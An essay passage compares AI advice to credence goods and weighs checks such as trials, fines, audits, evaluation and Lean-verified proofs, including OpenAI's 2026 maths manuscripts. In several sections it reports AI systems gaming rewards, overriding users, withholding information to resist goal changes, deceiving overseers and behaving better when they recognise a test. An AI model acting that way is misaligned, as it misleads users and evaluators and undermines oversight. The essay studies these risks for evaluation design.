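An AI's track record is still useful, because people can see that a computer wins at chess without being able to play better than it does. But anyone can see the full result of a chess game, while the buyer of a credence good can see only whether the remedy was sufficient, not whether a smaller one would have been enough. Goldman's use of track records therefore protects buyers much better against undertreatment than against overtreatment.

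A controlled trial can reveal overtreatment without the help of a superior expert. Suppose an AI system recommends surgery for 1,000 patients. A hospital could randomly assign half of them to surgery and half to a cheaper treatment. If 90% recover in both groups, most of the operations were probably unnecessary, and the researchers can conclude this without understanding how the system chose its patients. Doctors judge many drugs the same way, without fully understanding how the drugs work.

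Trials need many similar cases and results that arrive reasonably soon. They also measure averages, so a trial might show no overall benefit from the surgery even though a few patients needed it. And doctors may consider it unethical to withhold an operation that a very accurate system recommends. Trials don't help with a decision that someone makes only once, such as whether to sell the family business.

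### What a fine can change

A court can fine the developer of an AI system, but the system has no savings or career to lose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates why this matters with a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. Her contract doesn't mention a vase that later appears in her path, but she walks around it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that penalties imposed from outside "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context".

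A fine can work by deterring the developer, even if it has no effect on the model itself. A garage owner can instruct, reward or dismiss a mechanic, but an AI developer can change a model's behaviour directly by retraining it. A large enough fine could therefore improve an AI system more than it would improve a garage.

This works only for faults that the developer can detect. Suppose a model cuts corners in two ways and the people who grade its answers notice only one. Training reduces that one, so complaints fall, but the other remains and may become more common if it earns good grades.

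Even a visible goal can be a poor substitute for the real one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an AI system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to collect points by circling around the targets and never finished the race. They also cite an example from economics, in which a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The garage can count repairs but can't measure honest diagnosis. Economists have concluded that it's sometimes better to reward the measurable task less, to avoid drawing effort away from the one that nobody can measure.

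A 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, summarised in a comment under Hanson's essay, suggests that training can outweigh the incentives of a particular situation. Shopping agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training and adjusted less when the researchers changed who knew what. Both models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

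A more capable system might also resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a system that withholds information to stop its developer from changing its goals. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that agents built on language models may disclose information selectively or deceive their overseers when their objectives conflict. A developer fined for such a system would still have to find out what to fix.

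Penalties aren't the only reason human experts behave well. In the 2011 laboratory market, some sellers always supplied the right remedy even without safeguards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building something similar into AI, so that a system counts it as a loss when it predicts that a community would condemn its action. Such a system won't recommend an unnecessary operation if it avoids whatever people would condemn if they knew about it, but it might if it avoids only what they are likely to discover.

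### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model that detects a test could also behave better than usual, even if nobody designed it to. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Researchers can measure how well a model tells tests from real use by showing it a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asking which are which. In published studies, leading models have done clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly. Developers have also seen models remark during a test that it looks like one. These findings don't show how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. That is harder to measure, because researchers need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

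More testing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model cuts corners on 10% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will cut corners on 2% of the tests. With 10,000 tests, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the examiner will be very confident of a figure that is a fifth of the true rate.

Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests instead of invented ones. For example, once a hospital has confirmed a diagnosis, an examiner can remove the patient's name and submit the original symptoms and scans. A real request has few features that mark it as a test. But dangerous situations, such as a chance to steal money or disable a safety system, are harder to find in ordinary records, so examiners usually have to stage them.

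A model's failures in a test are also more informative than its successes. The examiner learns something from cheating whether or not the model recognised the test, but when the model behaves well, the examiner has to consider whether it would have done the same with a customer.

### The same seller, thousands of times

AI is easier to examine than people in some ways. The researchers who took broken computers to Austrian repair shops could hardly have gone back to each shop 100 times, but an examiner can give a single AI model 10,000 cases with known answers. If the model errs on 5% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with more than 4 points for 100 cases.

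The examiner can also run the model again from the same starting point. The Austrian researchers had to tell different shops different stories about insurance, because a repairer who had heard one story would remember it when he heard the other. A model doesn't remember earlier conversations unless its developer has given it memory, so the examiner can send the same request twice and mention insurance only the second time. If she repeats this with 1,000 requests, she can measure how much mentioning insurance affects that model, whereas the audits of human sellers measured only the average effect across many sellers.

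The examiner can also test an AI system for undertreatment without hurting anyone, for example by having an invented patient describe chest pains to it 1,000 times. The researchers who audited Swiss dentists had ruled out testing for undertreatment as unethical.

The results of testing a model can benefit everyone who uses it afterwards, while a surgeon's exam covers only one surgeon. But the results apply only if users get the same model, instructions and tools that the examiner tested, and a provider can change any of these. An update may also alter the model's behaviour, so the examiner has to repeat the tests, though repeating them is cheap.

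Researchers can also look inside a model, which they can't do with a dishonest mechanic. They can record its internal calculations, search them for patterns that appear when it deceives or recognizes a test, and see how its behavior changes when they suppress those patterns. They can often read its written reasoning too. But researchers don't yet understand most of what happens inside a large model, and its written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer.

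### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a weak judge can sometimes check the work of a much stronger expert. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. The computer only has to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones by accepted rules, which doesn't require the ability to find proofs. A reader who trusts Lean can therefore accept a proof without trusting its author.

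OpenAI tested this approach on a large scale when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and belong to 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

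OpenAI withdrew three mathematics preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A mistaken sign had invalidated one argument and, with it, a construction used in two other papers (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified papers first.

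Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. With those proofs, mathematicians are back in the position of Goldman's novice, or only slightly better off. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

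### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks a proof of the statement that somebody typed into it, which may not be the statement people care about. Epoch AI used Lean for a collection of 68 unsolved problems. Other researchers had already translated 50 of them into Lean, and Epoch had an AI system translate the remaining 18. Epoch says a proof that passes Lean's checks can be trusted as long as the problem was translated correctly, and warns that its own translations may contain errors.

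Programmers face the same difficulty when they prove that software works. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the formal requirement is that every number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The requirement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A customer who can't read formal requirements won't notice the omission, so the requirement is itself a credence good.

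The written explanation can also differ from the checked proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. Anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would have trusted an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

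Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts related to his field. Infobae reports that he considered only seven of them relevant and found only one that Lean had verified. In credence-goods terms, a checked proof protects the buyer against a remedy that doesn't work, but it doesn't show whether he needed the remedy.

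A developer can vouch for its AI's work when proof is missing. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers a smaller set of ten results, OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of manuscripts whose arguments its model generated. This resembles a warranty, although the only obvious penalty for an error is embarrassment. The company has asked for more trust with a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

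Most advice can't be proved like a theorem. A computer can check that the arithmetic in a tax return is right, that a contract uses its defined terms consistently and that a program meets a stated requirement. But it can't prove from accepted rules that a patient should have an operation, because that depends on uncertain facts about his body and on how much he minds the risk.

### From known answers to unknown ones

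Tests with known answers are most useful if they help predict how accurate a model is when nobody knows the answer. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without an error, an examiner can be 95% confident that it errs on less than 0.1% of questions like those. But suppose experts can't answer one in ten of the questions real users ask, so the test includes none of that kind. The model could be wrong about all of them, which would make its overall error rate about 10%. The examiner can't rule this out by adding another million questions that experts can answer.

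OpenAI's manuscripts show how hard it is to extend a record this way. The verified 42% aren't a random sample, so they don't prove that the rest are equally reliable. Some results may lack a Lean proof because they belong to fields that are hard to translate into Lean, and others because a mistake in the original proof stopped the translation. Mathematicians could learn more by choosing 50 unverified results at random and checking them thoroughly, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a random share of the auditors' readings. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how selective the company had been.

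Training can widen the gap between questions whose answers can be checked and those whose answers can't. A developer can easily reward a model for correct answers in mathematics and programming, which a computer can check. If the developer rewards those heavily and relies only on human approval elsewhere, the model may improve at checkable work while learning to sound convincing about everything else. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair makes the same mistake. High scores in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a model gives honest business advice.

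Goldman's eclipse suggests a better test. An examiner can ask questions that nobody can answer yet, store the model's replies and check them once the answers are known. For example, a biopsy later shows whether a lump was cancer, and a court decides whether a clause was enforceable. A model that has answered thousands of such questions correctly has shown that it can go beyond what people knew at the time, and that it wasn't just recalling answers from its training. If it also did better than the best human experts on the same questions, there is a good case for following it on the next question of that kind, even when those experts disagree.

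A track record justifies less trust as the next question becomes less like the earlier ones. A model that has correctly predicted 10,000 biopsy results deserves a good deal of trust about the next lump. Its record is much weaker evidence about whether a patient with a small, slow-growing cancer should have it removed, because he will never find out what would have happened if he had chosen differently.
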